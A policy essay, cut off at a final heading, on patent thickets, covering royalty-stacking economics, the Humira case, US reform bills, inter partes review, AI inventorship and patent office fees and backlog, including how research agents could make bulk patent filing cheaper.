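A thicket is a large number of overlapping patents in force at the same time around one product or technology. It differs from evergreening, which makes a product's protection last longer. A drug with sixty overlapping patents that all expire in 2033 has a thicket, even though fifty-nine of them add no time. A drug with only two patents, one expiring in 2033 and the other in 2041, has longer protection but no thicket.

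The patents in a thicket may belong to many companies, as in smartphones, or to one, as with some best-selling drugs. Many owners tend to charge too much in total, because each sets its royalty without regard to the others. A single owner avoids that problem but can keep rivals out by holding many patents, even if most of them would not survive a challenge. Research agents make it cheaper to add a patent in either case.

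### Why several owners charge more than one

In 1838 the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot considered a brass maker that had to buy copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. He showed that the brass would cost more than if a single firm sold both metals, and that the two monopolists would together earn less than that firm. *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro 2001) explains that the same thing happens when different firms own the patents needed to make one product. The resulting build-up of charges is called royalty stacking.

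Suppose a scooter battery costs $40 to make, and competition keeps its price at that cost plus royalties. At a price of p dollars, customers buy 100 − p thousand batteries a year. If the royalties on each battery add up to R dollars, the price is 40 + R and sales are 60 − R thousand. A company that owned every necessary patent would choose R to maximise R × (60 − R), which gives a royalty of $30.

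Now suppose two companies own the patents and each charges $15. If one raises its royalty to $16, sales fall from 30,000 batteries to 29,000. Its income rises from $450,000 to $464,000, while the other company's falls to $435,000, so together they earn $1,000 less. The other company has the same reason to raise its royalty, and they stop only when each charges $20. With N owners, each charges 60/(N + 1) dollars.

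| Owners | Royalty to each | Total royalties | Price of a battery | Batteries sold | Owners' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $30 | $70 | 30,000 | $900,000 |
| 2 | $20 | $40 | $80 | 20,000 | $800,000 |
| 5 | $10 | $50 | $90 | 10,000 | $500,000 |
| 11 | $5 | $55 | $95 | 5,000 | $275,000 |

Shapiro proves a more general result. Let D(p) be the number of batteries sold at price p, and D′(p) the change in sales for each extra dollar, which is negative. If licensing costs the owners nothing, each raises its royalty r until

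D(p) + r × D′(p) = 0

Adding up this condition for all N owners gives

N × D(p) + R × D′(p) = 0, or R/p = N/ε

where ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. For one owner, R/p = 1/ε is the standard formula for a monopolist's markup, so N owners charge N times the monopoly markup. In the table, total royalties rise more slowly than that because customers become more sensitive to price as the battery gets more expensive.

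The result depends on the battery maker needing every patent. If either of two patented coatings would work, the patent owners have to compete and royalties fall.

Shapiro is even more concerned about timing. Switching to an unpatented coating might cost a battery maker $50,000 during the design stage but $4 million once the factory is running. A patent owner who approaches the company during the design stage can therefore ask for about $50,000, while one whose patent is granted after the factory opens can ask for nearly $4 million for the same invention. Shapiro calls this hold-up and sees little that companies can do about it unless patent law changes.

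### One owner with twenty weak patents

Suppose a company has 20 doubtful patents on a drug, and a rival that challenges any one of them has a 90% chance of getting it cancelled. One surviving patent may be enough to keep the rival off the market, so it needs to win every time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of that is

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

With 5 patents the chance would be 59%, and with 50 it would be about half of one percent.

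Suppose the rival would earn $30 million from its version of the drug and each challenge costs $300,000. Against one patent, it can expect a profit of $26.7 million. Against 20, the challenges cost $6 million and the expected earnings are about $3.6 million, so it stays out of the market. It could save money by challenging one patent at a time and giving up after the first defeat. It would then pay for about nine challenges on average, or $2.6 million, and could expect a small profit. But if each challenge takes more than a year, the patents will probably expire before the rival finishes.

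The assumption of independence is doubtful. Patents in the same family share a description, so a forgotten thesis that defeats one may defeat several. If the 20 patents belong to four families, and the patents in each family are either all defeated or all upheld, the rival's chance of defeating all 20 rises to 0.9^4, or 66%. If the outcome for all 20 depends on a single document, the chance is 90%. The rival may also be able to avoid some of the patents by changing its product.

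A company that understands this could try to make the outcomes more independent. It could tell a research agent to spread the patents over unrelated features, such as a stabiliser, a purification step and the shape of a syringe, so that no single document could be used against more than one patent.

### Where companies block one another

Patent examiners in Europe list the earlier documents that threaten each application's novelty or inventive step. If company A owns a patent that threatens company B's application, A can be said to block B. In *How to measure patent thickets*, von Graevenitz, Wagner and Harhoff used these lists to count "triples", groups of three companies in which each blocks the other two. Triples are harder to resolve than pairs because any deal between two of the companies depends on what the third does. The table shows the average number of triples in selected fields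 between 1980 and 2003.

| Field | Average number of triples |
|---|---|
| Audiovisual technology | 94 |
| Telecommunications | 78 |
| Semiconductors | 53 |
| Information technology | 48 |
| Organic fine chemistry | 6 |
| Pharmaceuticals and cosmetics | 3 |
| Biotechnology | 0 |

Organic chemistry had almost as many patent applications as telecommunications but a small fraction of the triples, so the number of applications doesn't fully explain the differences. In electronics, one product can contain hundreds of patented parts from different companies, while a chemical product tends to depend on fewer inventions.

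Biotechnology could still have thickets despite its count of zero. The count excludes cases where a company's patents block each other, so a thousand patents around one drug would add nothing if they all had the same owner.

### Effects on newcomers and later research

*Technology Entry in the Presence of Patent Thickets* (Hall, Helmers and von Graevenitz, 2015) used triples to study about 20,000 British companies, half of which had applied for patents. It looked at whether and when each company first applied for a patent in each of 34 fields. Companies were more likely to enter fields with fast-growing science and closely connected inventions. Among fields similar in those respects, large and small companies alike were less likely to enter those with more triples.

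Hall and colleagues' study counts first patent applications rather than first products, so it measures competition only indirectly. They also say they cannot calculate the overall effect on society. They cite a study of the software industry in which a 1% increase in the number of existing patents was associated with a 0.8% fall in the number of companies entering a market. That result is closer to what matters for customers, but it is also a correlation.

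Court rulings allow a better test of cause and effect. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) uses the US patent appeals court's random assignment of judges to cases. Some judges voted to cancel patents in 24% of their cases and others in 76%, so a patent's survival depended partly on luck. Without this randomness, comparing cancelled patents with surviving ones would be misleading, because owners probably fight hardest for the patents with the most commercial promise.

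Galasso and Schankerman studied 1,357 rulings and found that cancelling a patent raised later citations to it by about 50%. They treat citations from other companies' patents as a sign of follow-on research. The increase didn't begin until two years after the ruling, as would be expected if companies had started new projects rather than just heard about the case. It came entirely from small companies building on patents that large companies had owned. The effect appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology.

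These were single patents, not thickets, and only about one US patent in 2,000 reaches a validity ruling in this court. For most of these patents, cancellation had no clear effect. The effect that did appear was concentrated in fields where many companies own the relevant patents, which supports the idea that negotiating with many owners is part of the problem. The lack of an effect in drugs doesn't show that drug thickets are harmless, since their main harm would be high prices, not lost research.

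In a 2019 paper, Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on later scientific papers, clinical trials or diagnostic tests. They compared genes in applications that the US patent office granted with genes in applications it refused, and also used differences in how strict examiners are. Earlier biomedical studies cited by Galasso and Schankerman had found that intellectual property cut follow-on research by 20% to 40%. One of those studies concerned genes in a database that the company Celera controlled by contract rather than through patents, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

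### Humira

The best-known drug thicket surrounds Humira, an injected antibody for rheumatoid arthritis and other immune diseases. The FDA approved it at the end of 2002. Its main US patent expired at the end of 2016, but by then its owner, AbbVie, had many others on how to make, formulate and use the drug. The total eventually passed 130.

Humira is a biological drug. Its cheaper competitors are close copies called biosimilars, since nobody can reproduce a large biological molecule exactly. When Amgen applied to sell a biosimilar, AbbVie listed 61 patents that it believed Amgen would infringe, and in 2016 it sued over ten of them. They settled in September 2017. Amgen launched its version in Europe in October 2018, when extended protection on the antibody itself ran out there, but had to wait until January 2023 in the United States.

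The patent office cancelled some of AbbVie's patents on dosing after other companies challenged them. But more than a hundred patents stayed in force, and the remaining challengers settled too.

Some of the US delay could have had other causes, because European courts and drug regulators also work differently from those in the US. Nobody knows how many of AbbVie's patents would have survived a trial. In 2022 a US appeals court rejected a claim by buyers of Humira that the thicket broke competition law. The judges found that owning many patents is not unlawful in itself, so the buyers would have needed to show more than the number of patents AbbVie held.

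Settlements can also let competitors in before the last patent expires. The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP, 2026), which campaigns for strong patent rights, says generics of the multiple sclerosis pill Aubagio arrived in 2023, although some of its patents ran until 2034. But 2034 is the right comparison only if the patents were valid and the generics infringed them. If, for example, a court would have cancelled the patents in 2021, the settlement delayed generics by two years.

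### Doubts about the harm

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor, argues that the gridlock the theory predicts has rarely appeared. Companies that lose money from a thicket have good reason to cooperate, and they often find ways to share their patents. In the battery example, the five owners give up $400,000 a year by setting their royalties separately, so we would expect them to try hard to reach a deal.

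Edward Egan and David Teece reviewed the research on thickets and complained that economists use the word for several distinct problems, then treat evidence of one as evidence of the others. Teece has also argued that thickets are a feature of technologies that are advancing quickly. The study by Hall and colleagues partly supports this, since companies were drawn to complex fields with plenty of new science. But among comparable fields, those with more mutual blocking still had fewer newcomers. Deals among established companies could explain both findings, because they may keep an industry working without helping an outsider that has no patents to trade.

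IPPI (2026), a research centre at the University of Akron's law school, offers more evidence against relying on patent counts for drugs. It cites a study of 131 top-selling drugs that found no significant correlation between a drug's patent count and how long it was protected. IPPI also reports that brand-name companies decline to sue in more than a third of generic makers' patent challenges. As with the stable average wait for generics, the lack of a correlation could hide an effect of extra patents if rivals fight harder over heavily patented drugs.

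### What AI does to the cost of a thicket

All of this evidence concerns patents that people wrote. SoftBank's portfolio is the only prominent example of a dense collection of patents that AI may have helped to build, and nobody has measured its effect on rivals. We can still work out which tasks AI would make cheaper.

US continuations seem particularly well suited to research agents. A company can keep a patent family open for years by always having one application pending. When a rival launches a product, the company can search its original description for anything that resembles the product and draft new claims to cover it. The resulting patents normally expire with the rest of the family, so they make the thicket denser without making it last longer. A person has to do this product by product, while an agent could watch every launch in the industry and have draft claims ready the next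 day.

The original description must support the new claims, but an agent can help with that too by filling the first application with hundreds of variations. The Mitsubishi Electric researchers requested something similar in their prompt for "embodiment expansion." Long descriptions could make hold-up more common, because a rival that searches the existing claims before building a factory will miss claims written later.

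AI also makes it much cheaper to check existing claims. Suppose a battery maker's lawyer charges $400 an hour and has to study 400 patents at three hours each, for a total of $480,000. If an agent can reliably rule out 95% of the patents, the lawyer reads only 20, for $24,000. Even if the thicket then grows to 4,000 patents, the lawyer reads 200, for $240,000, which is half the original cost. Park Byung-wook (2026), a Korean patent specialist, warns that more patents mean higher costs for searching and redesigning products, even when each patent is narrow. Better searching can outweigh this, as in the example, as long as lawyers can trust the agent's exclusions.

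An agent may also find a way around a patent. If it discovers an unpatented coating that works as well as a patented one, the patent's owner can no longer charge much, which would directly reduce royalty stacking.

But getting a bad patent cancelled is still expensive. An agent might find a convincing old document against each of 20 patents in an afternoon, but the rival would still need lawyers, expert witnesses and months of the judges' time for each one. The owner's main cost is drafting, which AI has already made much cheaper. So for drugs, the owner probably gains more from AI than its rivals do. In electronics the balance is less clear, because most large companies both own patents and need to use other companies' patents, and they can all use the same tools.

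### Terminal disclaimers

A terminal disclaimer lets a company patent an obvious variant of its own invention, as long as the second patent expires with the first and stays under the same owner. This prevents evergreening but still lets the company build a thicket. In a letter to the government, the Office of Representative Jodey Arrington (2025) describes a drug with twelve patents that carry such disclaimers. One claims that patients improve by week 24, and another that they do so by week 52.

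In May 2024 the US patent office proposed a much harsher condition. A patent with a terminal disclaimer would become unenforceable if a court or the office cancelled any claim in a patent it was tied to. If all 20 patents in the earlier example carried disclaimers tying them to one another, the rival would need to win only once instead of every time, and its first challenge would have a 90% chance of success.

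The rule would have threatened good patents too. If each of the 20 had a 90% chance of surviving, the rival would still have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of defeating at least one, and the others would fall with it. The office withdrew the proposal in December 2024. In April 2026 consumer and patient groups asked Congress to revive the idea, according to IPWatchdog's *Consumer, Patient Groups Push for Fast Markup of ETHIC Act* (2026).

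IPPI defends terminal disclaimers as a limit on patents and argues that a group of patents linked by them works much like one patent with many claims. This is partly right, because a rival facing one patent with 20 separate claims would also have to defeat every claim that covered its product. But the rival could usually do so in one proceeding and could read all the claims before starting. With a linked group, an owner who still has an application pending in the family can add another patent after the rival has won.

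### Charging more for late continuations

Since January 2025, the US patent office has charged an extra $2,700 for a continuation filed more than six years after the family's first filing date, and $4,000 after nine years. Small companies pay less. The surcharge is well targeted because late continuations are the most likely to surprise a rival that has already built its factory.

The surcharges are probably too small to matter much. In the earlier example, AI cut the cost of an application from $10,000 to $1,000. A $4,000 surcharge raises that to $5,000, still half the original cost. Twenty late continuations would add $80,000 in surcharges, which the owner of a drug like Humira would hardly notice. A company can also avoid the surcharge by having an agent write all the variants in the first six years, though that would at least give competitors earlier notice.

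Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Says Quality-Control Measures Aren’t Weaponization* (2026) reports that the office has also done a quality-control study of "sprawling" patent families. An inventor suing the office has suggested that it was reviving a programme that once secretly flagged some applications for extra attention, but the office denies this.

### Limits on the number of patents in a lawsuit

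Two bills in the US Congress would let a company keep all its drug patents but limit how many it could use against a competitor. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

The Eliminating Thickets to Increase Competition Act, or ETHIC Act, would limit a company suing a generic or biosimilar maker to one patent from each group linked by terminal disclaimers. If the 20 patents formed four groups, the rival would face four patents, and its chance of clearing them all would rise from 12% to 66%. The bill has sponsors from both parties. A Senate committee heard testimony in favour of it in November 2026, but neither chamber has passed it.

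Supporters sometimes exaggerate the problem. The Office of Senator Peter Welch (2025) cites an investigation that found more than 600 patent filings on 12 drugs, which could add 290 years of monopoly in total. That averages about 24 extra years per drug, but only in theory.

IPPI's best objection to the ETHIC Act is that a company would have to choose its patents when it sued, before seeing evidence of how the competitor makes its drug. The company might pick a patent that the competitor turns out not to infringe, and it could not switch to a better one from the same group. Congress could fix this by allowing one substitution after the two sides exchange evidence.

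IPPI also disputes a witness's claim that the bill would have brought biosimilars of Stelara, an antibody for psoriasis and bowel disease, to market sooner. Stelara's owner had asserted six patents against Amgen. Four of them covered manufacturing and belonged to two families, so under the bill the owner could still have asserted four of the six.

Companies could also try to avoid the limit. It applies only to patents linked by disclaimers, and an applicant needs a disclaimer only if the examiner considers the new invention an obvious variant. A company might argue with the examiner instead, or use an agent to find variants just different enough to pass. IPPI expects more such disputes, and expects some patents to last their full term because they carry no disclaimer. The bill could then make some thickets less dense but protection longer.

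The Affordable Prescriptions for Patients Act has come further. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 21 July 2026, after passing an earlier version in 2024, but the House has not passed it. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), the owner of a biological drug could use at most 20 patents of certain kinds in a lawsuit against a biosimilar maker. At most 10 of these could have been granted after the owner gave the biosimilar maker its list.

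The cap mainly counts patents that the company filed more than four years after the drug's approval. The cap uses the actual filing date, so a continuation counts as late even if it keeps the date of a much older application. Patents on using the drug to treat patients don't count, and a judge can raise the limit for good cause. The biosimilar maker loses the benefit of the cap if it skips the information exchanges the law requires.

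A limit of 20 patents would not have affected AbbVie's 2016 lawsuit, which involved ten, or the Stelara case. It could still help by making a threat to sue over 60 or more patents less credible. A company with research agents could file most of its manufacturing patents within the first four years, so that the cap would not apply to them. The bill would therefore work best against owners who wait to see what a competitor is making before they file.

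The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the cap would save taxpayers $1.8 billion over ten years, according to Patients For Affordable Drugs Now's *Senate Bills Take Aim At Drug Industry Tactics That Block Competition* (2025). The office of Senator Josh Hawley, a sponsor of the ETHIC Act, puts that act's savings at $16 billion over ten years. The act also covers generics and could remove many more patents from a lawsuit than the cap could, but a sponsor's estimate deserves more caution than the budget office's.

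C4IP urged congressional leaders on 4 December 2026 to keep both bills out of any year-end package, arguing that the bills would weaken incentives to develop medicines. It also says in *Myths vs. Facts* (2026) that large patent families are often most common in electrical technology. That is consistent with the count of triples, but both bills apply only to lawsuits over drugs, so neither would affect thickets in electronics.

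### Patent pools and defensive networks

Owners can solve royalty stacking themselves by forming a patent pool, which licenses all their patents together for one fee. In 1917, for example, the Wright and Curtiss companies and others pooled the patents needed to build aeroplanes. In the battery example, a pool of all five owners would cut total royalties from $50 to $30. The price would fall from $90 to $70, and the owners' combined income would rise from $500,000 to $900,000.

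A patent pool can do harm if its patents are substitutes for each other. Two companies with competing coatings could use a pool to stop competing on price, so competition authorities have to watch for this. Shapiro favours pools of patents that a product needs together and opposes pools of substitutes.

Companies can also game the way a pool divides its income. Suppose the five battery companies contribute ten patents each and share the $900,000 in proportion to the number of patents, so each gets $180,000. If one of them uses an agent to add 40 trivial patents, it holds 50 of the 90 and gets $500,000. Some pools hire independent experts to decide which patents are essential, and this would matter much more if patents became easy to produce. A pool doesn't help with a drug thicket that has one owner, because that owner wants to keep competitors out rather than collect royalties from them.

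Companies that make products can also cross-license, with each letting the other use its patents. This works well between two large phone makers, but a newcomer with no patents has little to offer. Defensive networks are easier to join. Park recommends LOT Network, which has more than 6,300 members and covers more than 6 million patents. If a member sells a patent to a company that makes its money from lawsuits, the other members automatically get a licence, so the buyer can't sue them over it. A member with a large portfolio can still enforce its own patents against other members.

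### Cancelling patents after they are granted

A cheap way to cancel bad patents would help against almost any thicket. The main one in the United States is inter partes review, in which specialist judges at the patent office check a patent against earlier patents and publications. BSA's *USPTO’s Patent Policy Shift*, a paper from a software industry lobby, puts the cost of a review at $100,000 to $350,000 and the cost of a court case at up to $4.5 million. Members of Congress who support the ETHIC Act put the cost of a review at up to $1 million per patent for biosimilar makers, according to Ripon Advance's *Arrington, colleagues urge administration’s support of ETHIC Act*.

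Reviews lose much of this cost advantage against a thicket. At $225,000 each, the middle of BSA's range, twenty reviews cost $4.5 million, which is BSA's figure for the most expensive court case. And a court can consider several patents in one lawsuit.

Since 2025 it has also become much harder to get a review. BSA reports that the patent office agreed to 72% of requests in the third quarter of 2024 but 35% a year later. In October 2025 the office proposed rules that would turn away more requests on procedural grounds, and a memo in March 2026 added considerations such as the size of the company asking and whether it manufactures in the United States. Officials can now refuse a request even if the patent is probably invalid. At the 2025 rate, a rival that requested reviews of 20 patents could expect to get about seven, and would have to fight the other 13 in court or settle.

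There is a case for some limits, because a large company can wear down a small inventor by challenging the same patent repeatedly, and investors need to know at some point that a patent is secure. But a rule against repeated challenges to one patent would deal with that problem without protecting patents that nobody has challenged before. BSA's members benefit from easy reviews because they are often sued over patents, but their interest doesn't change the fact that the numbers fell.

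The patent office could make reviews more useful against thickets by letting a rival challenge a whole group of patents linked by terminal disclaimers in a single proceeding, for one fee. The owner of 20 such near-identical patents could then no longer make a rival pay for 20 reviews. The judges would still decide on each claim separately, so one invalid patent would not invalidate the others. The cases would be larger and slower, and the judges would need a way to exclude claims unrelated to the rival's product.

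## Fixes aimed at inventions produced in bulk

A general fix for bulk filing has to work in any field. A cap on the number of patents in a drug lawsuit, for example, does nothing about 10,000 applications on software for managing shops. We can judge each proposal by whether it raises the cost of worthless applications more than the cost of good ones, how easily applicants can get around it, and what evidence there is that it works. Stricter disclosure rules and cheaper challenges to granted patents would also help in many fields, but most general proposals concern who can be an inventor, what counts as obvious, what applicants pay and how examiners work.

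### Requiring a human inventor

In 2018 Stephen Thaler, the founder of Imagination Engines, filed two British patent applications for ideas that Thaler credited to an AI system named DABUS. One was for a drinks container with a bumpy fractal wall, and the other for a light that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention. The Artificial Inventor Project, which speaks for Thaler's side, reports that both applications passed a preliminary check for novelty and inventive step before Thaler named DABUS as the inventor. Thaler later pursued the case in 18 jurisdictions.

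Most of them refused. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled the same way in 2023. South Africa granted a patent, but its patent office does not check whether inventions are new. The British judges said they were not deciding whether advances made by a machine alone should be patentable, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

Patent applications must name a person as the inventor almost everywhere, but countries disagree about what that person must have done. Germany's highest civil court held in 2024 that a human need only have caused the invention. Haug Partners' *Swiss Court Signals More Lenient Approach to AI Inventions* quotes a ruling that accepts as the inventor anyone who contributes substantially to the AI's processing of data, recognises the result as a patentable invention and applies for the patent.

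US law requires more. Under the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the inventor must have had a definite idea of the complete invention, clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it without extensive research. A general goal is not enough. The guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and lets inventors use ideas that these systems produce. It's unclear whether reading and understanding an agent's finished idea counts as conceiving it. Examiners will rarely have to decide, because the office presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors.

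A company with a research agent can satisfy this rule cheaply. If a chemist who costs $100 an hour spends ten minutes on each of the agent's 500 coatings, the rule adds about $17 to the cost of each application, whether the coating is worthless or excellent.

A company that names a false inventor can lose its patent later, for instance if a rival obtains the agent's logs in a lawsuit. But this risk falls mainly on valuable patents, because those are the ones companies fight over. The rule can also penalise applicants for being open about the AI's role. After the first refusals, Thaler's side filed again in Britain and at the European Patent Office, this time naming Thaler, and lost again. An applicant who had never mentioned the AI would probably have had no trouble.

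The evidence that the rule limits volume is poor. Courts in the two countries where filings jumped, Japan and Australia, have refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. Mallesons' *DABUS dismissed again* reports that company attorneys warned that naming AI systems as inventors could flood the US office with flawed applications, but applicants could flood it just as easily by naming humans. The better argument for the rule is that it gives the patent office a person to hold responsible.

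### What a skilled person with AI would find obvious

Ryan Abbott, a law professor whose team at the University of Surrey filed the DABUS applications, proposed a stricter test for the inventive step in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019). Abbott argues that once researchers in a field routinely use AI, the law should assume that the skilled person uses it too. If inventing by machine becomes standard in the field, examiners should ask what the machine would find obvious.

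This would affect bulk inventions much more than others, because the ideas that companies can file by the thousand are the ones any company's agent can find in an afternoon. Applicants would gain nothing by hiding their use of AI, since the standard would be the same for everyone. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman point out in *AI-Generated Inventions* that inventors who have no AI would have to meet the same standard. They add that examiners can currently combine documents only from the invention's own field or ones relevant to the inventor's problem, a limit that reflects how people read. If the skilled person has an agent that reads everything, the limit may have to be dropped, which would make patents even harder to get.

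Applying the test would be awkward. Say an examiner gives a standard agent the battery problem and every document from before the filing date. If the agent suggests the claimed coating in 3% of runs, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 runs is

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

so the number of runs could decide the case. An agent that lists 10,000 coatings will mention nearly everything, and it would be fairer to ask whether the agent ranks the claimed coating among the few worth making. The examiner would also need an agent that had learned nothing since the filing date, which means keeping old models for years. And the question must not give away the answer, as it would if the examiner asked what to add to zirconium-boron oxide.

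De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman see a further difficulty in distinguishing the AI system that found an invention from the imaginary one that could have found it. This is easier with people because they differ, so one chemist can have a brilliant idea that no ordinary colleague would have had. But if two companies rent the same model, the first one's success is close to proof that the second could have found the same invention.

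The best-known objection, summed up in Abbott's title, is that with good enough AI everything becomes obvious and nobody can patent anything. Some commentators have dismissed this as science fiction because AI works only within limits that people set, but that reply gets weaker as agents take over more of the research.

The loss would matter most where development is expensive, as with drugs. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman imagine a world in which every useful molecule is already known, and suggest that a government could auction the exclusive right to develop each one. A company would then gain nothing by describing 10,000 molecules. But it might buy a right just to stop a competitor from developing the molecule, so the government would need to take the right back from a winner who did no work on the molecule.

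Abbott's test has no track record. It seems the most promising of these ideas in principle, but also one of the hardest to apply. I expect patent offices to adopt a weak version first, by accepting that a skilled chemist has ordinary search and prediction software.

### Different rules for machine-made inventions

A country could also refuse to patent inventions that a machine made by itself, or protect them for a shorter term. If machines invent at almost no cost, 20 years of protection seems far too large a reward.

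De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman accept part of this argument but uneasily favour allowing such patents. Their main reason is that an invention usually needs further investment before anyone can buy it. Before 1980 the US government kept the patents on research it had paid for and offered only non-exclusive licences. Companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held. Where the government let companies keep the rights, the figure was 25% to 30%. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because companies would have been keenest to keep rights to inventions they already planned to use. Without patents, owners of inventing machines might also keep the results secret.

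The practical objection to separate treatment is that companies could conceal which inventions were machine-made. In 2000 the US patent office began giving business-method applications a second review, and researchers later found that applicants had worded their applications to stay out of that category. A rule against machine-made inventions would be easier to escape, because the facts about how an invention was made are inside the company. If the second decade of a patent is worth $1 million, a company would readily pay a chemist $17 to look at the coating and sign.

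A shorter term also conflicts with TRIPS, an international trade agreement that requires patents to last at least 20 years from filing. Countries might avoid the conflict by creating a new right that is not called a patent. But a legislature that considered the change would hear from every industry that wanted special terms, and the companies that stood to gain would lobby much harder than anyone representing the public. Separate terms could also distort research by giving a company a reason to hire pharmacologists for a job that an AI system would do better, or the reverse.

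De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman propose a voluntary version that removes the reason to hide. A company could ask the patent office to certify its agent as a reliable source of new and non-obvious inventions. The office would then grant patents on the agent's output, examining only a random sample. In return, these patents could expire sooner, or the owner could be required to license them on reasonable terms. A company could still apply in the ordinary way for full protection of its best inventions.

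Sampling would test the agent well but miss most of its bad patents. Suppose a certified agent files 1,000 applications, of which 100 are bad, and examiners check 50. They will find about five bad ones, and the chance that they find none is about half of one percent. But the other 95 or so will become patents unless the office withdraws the whole batch. The company would also have a strong incentive to train its agent on whatever the certifiers measured. Still, the examiners would spend 1,000 hours instead of 20,000, which could help a good deal during a surge in applications.

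### Fees

A fee works even if the patent office doesn't know how an invention was made. In 2018, Gaétan de Rassenfosse and Adam Jaffe reported that a substantial increase in US patent fees under a 1982 law had weeded out low-quality patents, especially among companies with large portfolios. This is the best evidence for any of the fixes so far. However, it comes from a time when people wrote every application, and the researchers had to judge quality by indirect signs.

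In the earlier example, a company with 1,000 ideas files 717 applications when each costs $1,000. The table shows what several extra fees would do. Under the rising fee, the company pays an extra $20 for its first application of the year, $40 for its second, $60 for its third and so on.

| Extra fee | Applications filed |
|---|---|
| None | 717 |
| $3,000 each | 264 |
| $9,000 each | 36 |
| Rising by $20 each time | 195 |
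| Rising by $20 each time, with the company split into ten | 510 |

A flat fee of $9,000 fully offsets the fall in cost, but it also stops the inventor of the wheelchair hinge. The patent on that hinge is worth $4,000 and has a 60% chance of success, so the inventor will spend at most $2,400 on it, and even the $3,000 fee is too much. Under the rising fee, the inventor pays $1,020 in total and goes ahead.

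Offices can also give small applicants a discount, as the US office does. But a large company could exploit discounts and avoid rising fees by filing through subsidiaries. In the last row of the table, the company spreads its ideas evenly over ten subsidiaries, each of which starts again at $20, and together they file 510 applications. To prevent this, the office would have to count related companies as one applicant, which can be hard, as tax authorities know. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman mention a fee that grows with the size of the owner's portfolio, which would have the same problem.

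Any fee removes the inventions worth least to their owners, so a worthless patent that might frighten a rival can survive a fee that stops the hinge. Renewal fees are better at picking out useless patents because an owner knows much more about a patent's value ten years after filing, but by then an examiner has already spent 20 hours on each one.

Patent fees in the United States change slowly. In *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos*, Kappos (2026) told Congress that the full process takes about two years and that the patent office has used its power to set fees seven times in fifteen years. Kappos, a former director of the office, was defending that power and considers the safeguards a strength. But SoftBank's surge in published applications took no longer than a fee change does.

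The office is also funded by fees, not taxes. A surge in filings therefore helps pay for more examiners, while a fee that deters too many applicants could leave the office short of money. Kappos recalls that the office froze hiring when income fell after the 2009 downturn, and that by May 2010 it had lost 127 examiners that fiscal year and replaced nine.

### How much time an application deserves

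In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), the law professor Mark Lemley argued that giving examiners more time to stop bad patents would mostly waste money. Examiners spent about 18 hours on an application. Only about 2% of patents led to a lawsuit, and far fewer went to trial. Lemley concluded that society does better to let courts study those few patents closely than to pay examiners to study all of them.

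Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman tested the assumptions behind this. The US office gives examiners less time per application each time it promotes them, so the researchers could compare the same examiner's work before and after a promotion. With less time, examiners searched less thoroughly and granted more patents. *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) uses these results to redo Lemley's calculation and reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates that giving examiners more time would save more in later lawsuits and examination costs than it would cost.

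The two sides can disagree because the value of extra examination depends on how often bad patents lead to lawsuits, as an example with invented numbers shows. If ten more hours on an application cost $1,000 and stop a bad patent one time in ten, the office spends $10,000 for each bad patent it stops. If 2% of bad patents lead to a lawsuit that costs $2 million, the average bad patent costs $40,000, and the extra time is well spent. If many trivial applications lower that share to 0.2%, the average falls to $4,000, and Lemley is right that the extra time isn't worth the money.

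Patents can also do harm without lawsuits, because a thicket of patents can keep a rival out of a market without a trial. Bulk filing therefore strengthens Lemley's argument about the typical patent but weakens it for patents that owners hold in large groups.

In 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited a study in which courts found about 40% of litigated patents invalid. Those patents may not be typical. The patent office's own assessment of its work is not much help either, since GAO found that supervisors' reviews probably make examiners' work look better than it is.

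### The backlog in the United States

The patent office would struggle to give examiners more time per application while hundreds of thousands are waiting. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (November 2026) reports that the office has instead required examiners to review more applications, cut their training and expanded its use of AI search tools.

| Date | Applications waiting for a first decision |
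|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 838,000 |
| September 2025 | 788,229 |
| April 2026 | About 777,000 |
| August 2026 | About 756,000 |

The office's director set a target of about 688,000 for the end of September 2026 (Squires, 2026), and in August the office was still 68,000 above it. The longer-term goal of fewer than 599,000 has no deadline. GAO thinks the office is unlikely to reach that goal before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. At the average pace from September 2025 to August 2026, clearing the remaining 157,000 would take about four and a half years, or until early 2031.

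The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025, and was still 7.6% in August 2026. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that the heavier workload could keep driving people out. New examiners take time to train, so an office that loses experienced ones can fall behind even if it replaces them all.

Meanwhile, the average wait for a final decision has grown by 11% since January 2025. The backlog is an imperfect measure of speed because it counts only applications that have had no decision at all. An office under pressure to reduce it can rush first decisions and let later rounds of correspondence slow down. That may be why the wait has grown, but the figures don't prove it.

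The USPTO announced in April 2026 that, for the first time in nearly a decade, it was issuing more first decisions than it received new applications. Filings were growing by only 2% a year. A rise of 17%, like Japan's in 2025, would add about 81,000 applications in one year and undo almost all the progress since January 2025. Japan is better protected because applicants there must request examination separately.

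Patent offices can share work, but so far they share little. One international programme lets an examiner speed up a case by relying on another country's results, but de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman note that it covered fewer than 1% of US applications in fiscal 2021.

### Examiners with AI, and drafts written for them

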